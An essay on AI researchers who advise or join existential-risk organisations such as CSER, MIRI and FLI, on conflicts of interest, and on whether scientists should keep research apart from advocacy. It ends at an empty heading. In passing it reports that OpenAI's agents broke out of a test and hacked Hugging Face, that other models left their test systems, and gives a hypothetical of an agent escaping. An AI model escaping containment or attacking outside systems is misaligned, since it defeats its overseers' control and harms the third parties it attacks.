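# AI researchers in existential-risk organisations: research, advocacy and conflicts of interest

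## The organisations, their advisers and what counts as a conflict of interest

Since the early 2010s, well-known researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have advised, led or publicly supported organisations that study or campaign on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, and an existential-risk organisation is one whose main purpose is to study or reduce such risks. Some belong to universities, some are small charities, and a few spend most of their effort persuading governments.

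People disagree about whether scientists should take part in existential-risk organisations. Some think a researcher who sees a serious danger ought to say so in public. Others think scientists should keep research separate from advocacy, meaning public efforts to bring about a particular policy or decision. Other critics worry less about individual scientists than about the field's donors and social networks, which may influence what scientists study and which dangers the public hears about. All of these arguments depend on details that are easy to confuse, such as which organisation a scientist has joined and what they do there.

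### Three kinds of organisation

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is part of the University of Cambridge. Hebden (2015), in *Playing with Technological Dominoes*, traces the idea for it to a chance taxi ride shared by the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in Copenhagen in 2011. Tallinn told Price that he now spent much of his time trying to persuade others to take the risk from AI seriously. Price later introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, who was already known for his interest in threats to humanity, and the three agreed to set up a centre. Rees's influence broadened its scope beyond AI to include synthetic biology, climate change and geoengineering. In its first years it was mostly a website and a network. According to CSER's *About us*, the first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, and the full-time team later grew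 to fourteen. Staff at a centre like this publish papers, hold seminars and apply for grants, much as they do in other academic units.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research non-profit that is not part of a university. For most of its history, it worked mainly on technical alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a campaigning non-profit founded in 2014. On the website where it republished Hebden's profile, it now calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, with more than 35 full-time staff, although MIRI and CSER are older. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments and several international bodies, at which ministers and UN officials called on states to begin negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Center for AI Safety,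 in San Francisco, also does technical research but is best known for the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which hundreds of researchers and executives put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

None of these organisations fits its label exactly. CSER lists reducing the risk of extinction as its first aim, ahead of studying it, and its staff advise governments. FLI has funded academic research. Whether a scientist is doing research or advocacy therefore depends partly on the organisation and partly on the scientist's role in it.

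### What an adviser does, and what others do

An advisory role is a named position, usually part-time and often unpaid, that offers guidance without running the organisation. CRDF Global, an American non-profit that promotes scientific collaboration between countries, describes its advisory council in typical terms, saying it "serves in a consultative capacity" to the directors and executive staff. The University of Sheffield's *External Stakeholder Advisory Board* is there to give the university's AI researchers "independent insight". Such a board can make recommendations, but it does not normally set the budget, hire staff or approve what researchers publish. CSER prepared its *Six Month Report* (2019) for its Management Board, which suggests that oversight lay with that board and not with the outside advisers.

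It is harder to find out how much advisers are paid and how many hours they work. When CSER welcomed Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, it announced that he would give "guidance and advice" to its researchers on the safe development of advanced AI. Its notice welcoming Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, described his achievements and his interest in global risks. Neither notice includes information about fees or how much time the work would take.

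Advisers give an organisation their reputation as well as their advice. Price told Hebden that CSER had picked people who were "extremely well-respected to counter any perception of flakiness" that such risks can carry. He thought it had worked, since AI risk had become a much more mainstream topic within two years. It did not make the centre rich, and its executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, complained that people wrongly expect a university to hand over money once a centre has famous names. Older bodies also use advisers in this way. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the magazine that sets the Doomsday Clock, has a Board of Sponsors made up of eminent scientists, and the geneticist George Church has been attached to both that board and CSER.

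CSER's record suggests that advisers do not necessarily endorse what the organisation says. When the website Edge put a question about machine intelligence to a large group of thinkers, seven people whom CSER counted as advisers replied, and their answers differed. Russell wrote about the difficulty of giving machines human values. Max Tegmark, a physicist, answered people who doubt that AI safety research is worth doing. The psychologist Alison Gopnik described how far AI still had to go to match even a small child. Rees, looking much further ahead, thought it inevitable that machines would replace biological brains. Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London and another of the seven, told the BBC in December 2014 that the right position was probably somewhere between that of AI researchers, who saw no substantial worry, and that of the public, who were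 much more worried.

A seat on an advisory board fairly suggests that the adviser thinks the organisation's questions are worth studying and is willing to be publicly associated with that view. But the organisation can still use the adviser's name to suggest more than that. CSER's *Risks from Artificial Intelligence* credits the growth of work on safe AI partly to "high-profile support" from advisers such as Musk. Readers of that claim are unlikely to ask which advisers disagreed.

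Some other roles tie a person closely to an organisation, and others hardly at all. Members of a board of directors share legal responsibility for what the organisation does, and the board can usually dismiss the chief executive. Future of Life Institute's *Our people* lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Tallinn as another director. At a university centre, however, "the director" is the employee who runs it. An employee receives a salary and works under direction. A grantee receives money for a stated project, usually while working somewhere else, and must report on it to the funder. A signatory has only agreed to a particular text at the time of signing.

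FLI's open letter of January 2015 on "robust and beneficial" AI shows several of these at once. It asked for more research on making AI systems do what people want. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatures from AI scientists and safety researchers, among them Tom Dietterich, then president of the main American AI society, and all three co-founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The letter was only a few paragraphs long, and most of these signatories had no other tie to CSER. The same notice separately names "our advisors" who signed: the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the physicist Stephen Hawking, Musk and Shanahan. Russell appears in it only as a Berkeley professor, although CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) had called him an external adviser a month earlier, so a single announcement is not a reliable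 guide to who belongs to which organisation.

Even signing a letter can have large effects. Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* records Musk as saying that he had seen all these leading researchers say AI safety was important, agreed with them, and was therefore committing $10 million. FLI administered the money as grants, open to applicants anywhere, and CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical AI research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics. Within a few days, Musk was an adviser to one organisation, a signatory to a letter from another, and the main donor to the second's grant programme. Tallinn, a founder of CSER, had paid for the conference that led to the letter.

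### CSER's board from 2014 to 2025

Russell had joined CSER's board by 28 February 2014, when he discussed his views on AI with GiveWell, a charity evaluator. GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) lists his board seat alongside his Berkeley professorship. He was about as strong an appointment as the centre could have made, because he and Peter Norvig wrote the field's standard textbook.

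CSER announced him together with the Princeton moral philosopher Peter Singer, whom it introduced as a leading figure in effective altruism. This movement uses evidence and reasoning to choose where to do the most good. It often comes up in connection with existential-risk organisations, partly because its donors have funded much of the work on AI risk.

In the spring of 2014 Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and the physicist Frank Wilczek brought the subject to a wide audience with a short article in The Independent. *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* responded to a Hollywood film then in cinemas. The four wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They argued that no physical law prevents people from building something that computes better than a human brain, and that a machine of superhuman intelligence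 could improve its own design. They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in history and, unless people learned to avoid the risks, possibly the last. They compared the world's response to hearing from aliens that they would arrive in a few decades and replying that the lights would be on.

Only one of the four, Russell, was an AI researcher. The article ended by complaining that little serious research on these issues went on outside non-profit institutes such as CSER, MIRI, FLI and the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at Oxford. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on CSER's advisory board, and Tegmark was also a founder of FLI. The University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned the three board seats on 6 May, and CSER's *Complacency in the face of AI risk* did the same. The biographical note at the foot of the article gives the four men's university posts, prizes and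 books, but leaves out the seats. Newspapers keep such notes short, and the organisations were plainly not hiding anything, but someone who read only the newspaper would not have known about the seats.

Shanahan was on CSER's advisory board, but the dates of his term are hard to establish. CSER called him one of its advisers in its January 2015 notice about the open letter, and again in *Murray Shanahan on the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, which links to an Imperial College item from the start of 2016. In 2017 he took a post at DeepMind and kept his chair at Imperial part-time, according to Edge's *Murray Shanahan*. His Imperial biography lists both jobs, giving his title as principal research scientist at what is now Google DeepMind, but doesn't mention CSER. Secondary accounts cite CSER's team page of November 2017 as evidence that he was still on the board then. If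 they are right, he worked for one of the leading AI companies while advising a centre that studies the dangers of what such companies build.

The board had changed by January 2025, when CSER published a list of fifteen members and a secretary. The list includes Rees and Tallinn, but also the centre's director and deputy director, so the board is less of an outside body than the phrase "advisory board" suggests. Russell, Shanahan, Tegmark, Boden and Musk are not on it. Old press notices naming someone as a CSER adviser can stay online after that person has left the board, so any claim that a scientist "is" affiliated needs a date.

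### When the organisation changes

In January 2024 MIRI set out three priorities, policy, communications and research, and said that the first two would probably rank above research from then on. It had begun shifting towards broad public communication the year before, through a TED talk, podcasts and a piece in *TIME* whose title called for shutting it all down (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that the organisation changed its priorities because its staff had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

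The communications strategy that followed was clearly advocacy. MIRI's stated objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide. MIRI still did some research. A member of its communications team, replying to a forum post by Roko (2024), described a new team working on technical governance and some remaining alignment research, "though much less than before". The same person said that MIRI's status as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, limited its work in Washington by restricting lobbying.

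When an organisation changes its strategy, its earlier associations can take on a different meaning. In 2014 Hawking and his co-authors named MIRI as one of a handful of places doing serious research on the risks of AI. Ten years later MIRI was campaigning for a worldwide shutdown, a policy the 2014 article does not mention. Anyone who had advised MIRI on mathematics in its earlier period would be in the same position, with a line on an old CV that now reads as support for a cause. Such a person can publicly break the connection, but few people review their past affiliations every time an organisation changes its strategy. The old tie does not show that the scientist holds the new view, though outsiders may infer that it does.

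### Conflicts of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when a secondary interest could unduly influence their professional judgement, whether or not it does. The judgement might be a research finding, a peer review or advice to a minister, and the secondary interest is something else the person stands to gain or lose by it. A judge who tries her own brother's case has a conflict even if her verdict is fair. On this definition, saying that a scientist has a conflict describes the scientist's situation and does not imply bias.

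The most familiar conflicts of interest are financial. If a computer scientist owns shares in an AI company and a government asks her whether such companies should need a licence, she has a conflict because her answer could change what her shares are worth. A financial conflict can also favour emphasising danger, since a researcher whose laboratory depends on grants from donors who worry about extinction has a financial reason to find that worry well founded.

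A non-financial interest is one other than money, such as a public position, a reputation or membership of a movement. A scientist who has spent ten years telling audiences that AI may kill everyone, and who then joins a panel that has to estimate how likely this is, would be embarrassed to conclude that it is very unlikely. A colleague who had spent those years ridiculing the idea would also be embarrassed if the panel's evidence supported it. These interests are harder to handle than shares, because people can sell their shares before joining a committee but cannot give up their reputations, and because those with strong public positions are often the ones who know the subject best. The best-known example of someone with several such interests is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has assessed the evidence, held grants and campaigned.

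A perceived conflict is a situation that a reasonable outsider could take for a conflict of interest, whether or not it is one. For example, someone who read the *Independent* article in 2014 and was impressed by the authors' standing might have discovered a year later that three of them advised CSER, one of the institutes they had singled out for praise. This would not prove anything about why they wrote the article, and they may well have joined CSER because they already believed what the article said. The reader might still feel a little misled, and one more line in the note on the authors would have prevented that.

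## The case for taking part: scientists who see a danger should say so

Some scientists who campaign on AI risk say that they helped build a technology they now consider dangerous, and that it would be wrong to keep quiet about it.

### Reasons scientists give

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work, Bengio (2026) wrote that he had long played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning, since he believed what he needed to believe to carry on with work he loved. He told himself that if the risks were real, they were remote, and other people would fix them in time. He could no longer keep this up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He concluded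 that AI was much further along than he had assumed, that researchers still did not know how to control what they were building, and that he could not leave his grandchildren's future to chance.

People who accuse campaigners of bias usually mean that campaigners have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Bengio says his career gave him the opposite, a reason to ignore it. His admission is easier to believe because it doesn't obviously benefit him, but he wrote it almost four years after the event and for a purpose. In the same letter he asks employees of the leading AI companies to leave, and says that LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025 to build safer AI, is short of time and people. His public standing now depends partly on the danger being real, so he could again believe what suits him.

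Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, left Google in May 2023 after ten years there. He told The New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it. He had once thought that machines cleverer than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. Hinton then objected on Twitter to the suggestion that he had left to criticise Google. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, which he thought had behaved very responsibly. He told the BBC that he had also left because he was 75 and because anything nice he said about Google would be more credible if he didn't work there.

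Hinton in effect took a position on conflicts of interest when he gave up his job. He thought that keeping it would affect what he could say about AI, or how people interpreted what he said, whether or not he was praising his employer.

The first edition of Stuart Russell's textbook with Peter Norvig, in 1995, already had a section asking what would happen if AI researchers succeeded. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Russell complained about colleagues who answer that success is a long way off. He compared them to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of petrol first. In October 2025 he signed a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that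 superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. According to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*, Russell said the proposal merely required adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers believed had a significant chance of causing human extinction.

Some researchers inside the companies now say similar things. The Standard carried a Reuters report on video testimonials by current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who insisted that their worries were sincere and not marketing. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both companies, said it was "on me and the rest of the field to be direct". Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, collected the videos, so they cannot show how common such views are. But people who criticise their employer on camera usually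 have something to lose, which is some reason to believe them.

### Other motives, and what the organisations gain

Scientists rarely say they joined an organisation for money or fame, so anyone who suspects such motives has to infer them from what the scientists stand to gain. The evidence is better for some gains than for others.

Influence over research is the easiest kind to document. FLI's 2015 letter asked for more work on AI safety, and Musk's $10 million soon funded some. LawZero is developing a system that would check other AI agents' actions and flag the dangerous ones, according to DCNews, a Romanian news site retelling an interview Bengio gave to The Guardian. Bengio offers it as an alternative to the trial-and-error training the big companies use. A scientist who sincerely believed the field was neglecting a danger would want this kind of influence, so it is not evidence of a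 hidden motive.

Money and staff give sceptics better grounds for suspicion, at least when the scientist runs the organisation. DCNews reports that the governments of Canada and Germany have promised LawZero up to C$300 million. Bengio had been warning about AI for about three years by then, so the money cannot explain why he started, although it may give him a reason to continue. Someone who only advises a university centre has no such budget.

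A well-known scientist can also make it safer for colleagues to hold an unpopular view. The organisers of the 2023 statement on extinction said this was one of their aims. In a preamble reprinted in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, they wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to open up discussion. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Reuters that many former colleagues had contacted him privately with their worries since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked the AI firm Hugging Face. Such people would benefit from well-known scientists speaking out, but this doesn't show that Hinton or Russell signed the statement for that reason.

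Prestige is the weakest explanation for why the most famous researchers campaign. Hinton and Bengio had won the Turing Award, and Russell had published his textbook, well before most people had heard of AI risk. But campaigning has brought them a different kind of prominence. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes a public debate that a few powerful voices dominate. A younger researcher might gain a good deal of prestige from being listed next to Hinton.

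The organisations probably gain more than the scientists do. CSER's advisers made its subject look respectable, and the names on FLI's letter helped attract Musk's money. Environmental campaigns benefit from scientists in the same way. Gregory, Bridle and Wilson (2024) report in *What is the role of scientists in meeting the environmental challenges* that students, colleagues, friends and family press scientists to join protests because their presence brings "gravitas".

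### Why speaking might be a duty

The argument that scientists have a duty to speak rests on their special knowledge, not their good motives. AI researchers can report things that other people cannot easily find out, such as how developers build these systems, what the systems can do and which safety problems remain unsolved. This knowledge entitles them to a hearing, but it does not settle whether a model could kill everyone, which also depends on computer security, economics and how governments react. Experts also disagree. LeCun rejects the conclusions of the two men with whom he shared his prize, and in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, only 3% of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their main worry.

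Most people think that someone who helped to cause a danger owes more to those it threatens than a bystander does, and Bengio and Hinton both say that their work helped to bring AI to this point. Hinton's excuse, that somebody else would have done it, may reduce the blame, but it hardly removes the duty to warn. A driver who spills oil on a road should put out a sign even if the next lorry would have spilled it anyway. On this argument, AI researchers have a stronger duty to warn than the astronomers and philosophers who sit beside them on advisory boards do.

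The argument also depends on the public being unable to judge the danger alone. Few people can read a technical paper on AI, and the companies that know most have a financial interest in how others see their products. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, points out that many people suspect the warnings are company hype, and argues that mathematicians can check the speed of progress independently. However, Bengio concedes that employees of the leading companies have vastly more information than the public, and a scientist who resigns to speak freely will gradually know less about what the newest models can do.

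Finally, silence also has consequences. Gregory and colleagues argue that if scientists stay out of direct action, other people may conclude that the situation is less serious than campaigners claim. They do not test this possibility, and two of the three work for the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds, a conservation charity that tries to influence policy. Still, it is plausible, especially when the scientist is already well known. If Hinton had retired in 2023 without comment, few people would have guessed that he was worried.

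### How the cost of a mistake changes the evidence needed

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner gave a reason why a scientist who waits for better evidence is not being neutral. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to act on, and Rudner argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We demand much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

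Suppose a researcher thinks a new AI agent might escape from its test system. If she raises the alarm, the laboratory will delay the test, which costs £10 million and removes the danger. If she says nothing and the agent escapes, the damage will come to £1 billion. She should raise the alarm if she thinks the probability of escape is above 1%, because 1% of £1 billion is £10 million. At 5%, silence has an expected cost of £50 million, five times the cost of the delay, so she should warn the laboratory even though she thinks the agent will almost certainly not escape. If an escape would do only £20 million of damage, the delay would be worthwhile only if she thought the probability was more than 50%.

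Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and developed it in a 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*. She holds that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the foreseeable harm their errors could do. In her view, values can help decide how much evidence is enough, but they must not take the place of evidence. The researcher in the example may speak up at 5%, but she may not tell the laboratory that the figure is 50% to make it listen.

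In 1956 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report the probabilities and let others decide what to do. Rudner had anticipated this and answered that settling on a probability already means accepting a hypothesis about it. Jeffrey's division of labour works well for weather forecasts, where forecasters can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, but less well for human extinction, where there is no such record and the probability rests largely on judgement.

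Weighing probability against loss is also harder when the loss is extinction. If the loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any warning, even one about an invented danger. The probability therefore needs to rest on evidence, and the calculation should include the harm from false alarms, including the chance that people stop listening.

### The precedent of the physicists

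In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell presented a statement on nuclear weapons to the press in London. Albert Einstein had signed it shortly before his death, and most of the eleven signatories were physicists. They warned that a war fought with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, urged governments to settle their disputes peacefully and called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. A group of 22 did so in 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The meetings became a permanent organisation, known as Pugwash, in which scientists from both sides of the Cold War took part as private individuals. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the American bomb project during the war, ran it for many years, and in 1995 he and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize.

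Admirers credit Pugwash with helping to make the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 possible, although it is hard to separate its influence from that of the governments' own negotiators. Pugwash shows that scientists can build a lasting organisation around a warning and keep the respect of their colleagues. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because by 1955 nobody doubted what nuclear weapons could do. Bengio draws on a less encouraging episode, the United States' 1946 offer to place the atomic bomb under international control, which failed within a year.

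### The Royal Society letter of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, 42 mathematicians who were Fellows or Foreign Members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, wrote to its president, Paul Nurse. OpenAI had recently announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics. The signatories wrote that in three months the leading models had gone from the level of a strong student to solving several open research questions. They thought it "highly likely" that the models were comparably strong in areas such as cybersecurity and the development of biological weapons, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society urged to declare AI 'emergency'*. They therefore refused to dismiss talk of extinction as hype. They asked the Society to use its influence to tell the government and the media that this was an emergency.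 The article doesn't mention any request for a particular law or policy.

The mathematicians' claims about mathematics were well supported, but their claims about everything else were less so. A computer can fully check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to training AI, whereas biologists have to wait for experiments.

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* addressed conflicts of interest by stating that none of its signatories had any significant involvement with AI companies. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, supported the letter and published Green's explanation of it on his blog, but his own work with the AI industry made him ineligible to sign. This rule dealt with money from AI companies. Mathematicians also have a non-financial interest, because AI may take over work that they love and are proud of. Excluding people for that interest would have left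 no one to sign.

The Royal Society had previously been more cautious. Around the time of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, it wrote of "risks that may, or may not, emerge", while noting that some of its Fellows were among those warning about them (Royal Society, 2023). After the summit, it joined three other academies in calling for work on immediate harms as well as longer-term concerns about existential risk (Academy of Medical Sciences, *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*).

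The Royal Society's most visible response in 2026 was a conference on mathematics in the age of AI. About 300 people attended at its London headquarters on 29 October, and at least 700 more took part online. Another 500 mathematicians had by then joined the letter's signatories, and Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, doubted whether the signatories had a conference in mind. The conference may not have been meant as an answer to them. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* describes it as a response to recent events in mathematics, and one of its two conveners was Ben Green, who had explained the letter on Tao's blog. The Society's summary, which Number 10's *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026) quotes, introduces it as a discussion of how mathematicians carry out, understand and share research. Several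 speakers worried that two American companies would control access to the best tools. According to Infobae's *Matemáticos temen que OpenAI y Anthropic controlen quién accede a los hallazgos* (2026), which cites The Observer, the meeting produced no joint statement and no date for further talks with the companies.

### The call for an international body in October 2026

On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, published a letter with much more specific demands. They were reacting to the attack on Hugging Face and other cases in which AI models had left their test systems. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, they wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks, and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. They argued that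 developers should keep such models disconnected from outside networks and under independent oversight until better methods exist.

The word "regulator" in the title of Riehl (2026), *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*, overstates the proposal. Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site, notes that the letter gives the new body no legal power over any company, and that the signatories want governments and security experts to help design it. One signatory, the Australian computer scientist Toby Walsh, compared the proposal to the way the airline industry learns from accidents. He added that countries could share reports without all adopting the same rules.

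Officials had taken up the subject before the letter appeared. In September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had suggested an international "technology stability board" that would help test models and report incidents. A few days before the letter's publication, the European Union's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters that the bloc's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue AI. Their comments, though not responses to the scientists, suggest that Canada would be more receptive to the letter than the EU would.

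LeCun, who did not sign the letter, has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures and are not evidence of an existential risk. The signatories partly agreed with him, describing some of the incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices" (quoted in Lowyat.NET's *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*). Someone who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense could have signed the letter without contradiction.

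### From a warning to a policy, and from a policy to a membership

A duty to warn does not automatically include a duty to back a particular policy. In the earlier example, a 5% chance of escape was more than enough to justify delaying the test, at a cost of £10 million. Suppose the researcher's friends want the laboratory to cancel the whole project, at a cost of £400 million. The chance of escape needed to justify that cost is 40%, and her estimate is still 5%, so she should refuse to support them. Backing the more expensive remedy requires more evidence. It also requires a view about who should pay, and her training gives her no special authority on that question.

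Scientists who warn of a danger often move quickly to the remedy. When Science published the paper *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, the University of Oxford (2024) quoted one author as calling it "utterly reckless" to make AI more capable before understanding how to make it safe, and then complaining that sandwich shops face more regulation than AI companies. The first remark draws on technical knowledge, but lawyers and economists may know more about whether regulation would work and what it would cost.

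On the other hand, a warning without a remedy may achieve very little. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people called for international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, without saying what the lines should be. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* judged that the appeal was unlikely to change much in practice, mainly because the American government opposed such efforts. Sometimes, too, the remedy follows closely from the expertise. A computer scientist who says that a model has escaped through an internet connection will almost inevitably recommend disconnecting it. The October letter is strongest on remedies of this kind and weaker on the design of international institutions.

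The duty to warn is weaker still as a reason to join an organisation. A scientist can warn people without joining one, by publishing papers, testifying to a parliament or signing a letter with fixed wording. An organisation can keep up the pressure for years and give a scientist staff and access to officials, as Pugwash did, but a member or adviser also lends support to whatever it says next. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn from research to campaigning shows how much an organisation can change. Membership may even make a scientist less useful to the public if that usefulness depends on being an independent witness.

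Bengio, who co-chairs the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, argued for restraint in The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* in September 2026. He said that "the problem with shouting very loudly" is that other people can shout loudly as well, and he wanted scientists to separate what they know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate. Roger Pielke Jr's honest broker would go further, setting out the policy options without arguing for any of them and leaving the choice to others. Gregory and colleagues think that scientists may openly argue for a policy in a serious enough crisis, provided that they are candid about their values and let others examine their evidence. On that view, a scientist who has given a clear public warning may join a campaign but has no duty to do so.

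## The case for keeping research and advocacy apart

Other people think scientists should warn about risks without campaigning for particular policies. The public mostly has to trust what a researcher says an AI model can do. If she also supports a particular law, her listeners cannot tell whether she is reporting everything she found or only the findings that support it. Even if she is honest, she may judge the evidence for her side too favourably. Politicians who oppose the law will then look for their own experts, and a dispute about policy becomes a dispute about facts that nobody outside the field can settle.

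The best-known defenders of keeping research and advocacy apart want scientists to advise governments, and object only when scientists mix that advice with campaigning.

### Merton's norm and Pielke's four roles

The sociologist Robert Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, described disinterestedness as one of four norms that he thought governed science. He saw it as a feature of the institution and not of individual scientists, as Hillmert (2021) explains in *Normative Structure of Social Science*. Merton wrote of a "distinctive pattern of institutional control of a wide range of motives", and did not mean that scientists should be indifferent to how their work turns out. A chemist's wish to win a prize or humiliate a rival does little harm as long as other chemists can repeat her experiment and she will suffer if it fails.

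Merton also saw that this control would break down when scientists dealt mainly with laypeople. Scientists mostly answer to colleagues who can catch them out, but with laypeople they have more opportunity to abuse their authority. An AI researcher who submits a paper on deceptive behaviour in models will face reviewers who ask about her controls. If she describes the same work on a podcast, hardly anyone listening will know what to ask. On this view, she may still go on the podcast, but people have less reason to rely on what she says there.

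In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr described four roles that an expert can play in policy. Suppose a minister asks an AI researcher whether companies should pause training larger models.

A researcher who is a pure scientist will keep publishing papers about how AI models change as they grow. A minister can read them, but she doesn't think advising him is her job.

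A science arbiter answers questions of fact. Whether companies should pause is not a question of fact, so in this role she would ask the minister for narrower questions, such as whether larger models find more security holes in software, or whether existing tests can catch a model that behaves well only during tests. She would answer these, say how sure she was and give no opinion on the pause.

As an issue advocate, she would tell him whether to pause and argue for that choice, trying to narrow his options to the one she prefers.

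An honest broker tries to widen the range of policy options. She would set out a pause, compulsory testing, licences, a register of incidents and no new rules, with the likely effects, costs and uncertainties of each. Few AI researchers know enough law and economics to do this alone, so the job usually needs a committee.

Pielke objects to what he calls stealth advocacy, not to open advocacy. Gregory and colleagues note that pure scientists and science arbiters can slip into stealth advocacy unintentionally. The researcher might tell the minister about three safety tests that a model failed and leave out the twenty it passed. Everything she said would be true, but he would adopt her opinion about the pause while thinking he had heard only facts. A scientist who advises a campaign group can avoid this by disclosing that role at the start. Avoiding it is harder for someone who gives evidence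 as an arbiter one week and campaigns the next, because the minister may remember only the first appearance.

### Advocacy disguised as science

Robert Lackey (2007), in *Science, Scientists, and Policy Advocacy*, made the same complaint about his own field. He was a fisheries biologist at the US Environmental Protection Agency, where people often asked scientists whether to remove dams that harm salmon. Biologists can estimate how removing a dam would affect the salmon. But in Lackey's view they cannot say, as scientists, that it should be removed, even if keeping it would be catastrophic for the fish, because the public also has to weigh other things. He later gave flood protection, irrigation and electricity as examples.

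Lackey objected to what he called normative science, which is science developed, presented or interpreted with an unstated policy preference in mind. The preference often shows in the choice of words. A clear-cut forest is "degraded" habitat for spotted owls but improved habitat for white-crowned sparrows and black-tailed deer, so Lackey wanted scientists to say "change", "increase" or "decrease". He disliked "ecosystem health" even more, because everyone knows that healthy is good and few people ask who chose the definition. AI researchers use similar words, such as "safe" and "aligned", and a minister who hears that a model is unsafe may not ask what it did, how often, or who set the standard.

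Lackey thought scientists had an obligation to explain their work to decision-makers, especially if the public had paid for it, and to correct people who misused it. They could also campaign, if they made clear that they had stepped out of their scientific role and accepted that their values counted for no more than anyone else's. But he warned that anyone who tries to supply neutral science and push a policy at the same time has a conflict of interest. He also asked whether outsiders could be expected to trust the journals of scientific societies that had adopted policy positions. One could ask a similar question about a university centre such as CSER, whose first stated aim is to reduce the risk of extinction.

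Almost nobody favours human extinction, which makes the AI case different from the salmon case in one important way. Gregory and colleagues ask why doctors can share clear goals for public health without causing alarm, while conservation scientists with similar goals for the planet are accused of overstepping. Lackey had already suggested that this is because people broadly agree that it is better to be healthy than sick, but have no such agreement about ecosystems. AI researchers who say that extinction would be terrible are in the same position as the doctors. They are no longer in that position when they call for a pause, because a pause might delay new medicines or put one country behind another, and people disagree about how much risk they would accept to avoid those outcomes.

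Kai Chan's reply to Lackey, *Value and Advocacy in Conservation Biology* (2008), rests on this distinction. Chan argued that believing biodiversity matters does not commit a scientist to any policy, because every policy trades biodiversity off against something else. He concluded that scientists should be open about their values but should not claim that science recommends a particular trade-off. He also thought that avoiding loaded words would not help much, because conservation biologists will always prefer some outcomes to others. Since they cannot avoid these conflicts of interest, he thought it better to state them. He and Lackey agreed on the main point, that a scientist who says "the science tells us to do this" is usually wrong.

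### Büntgen and his critics

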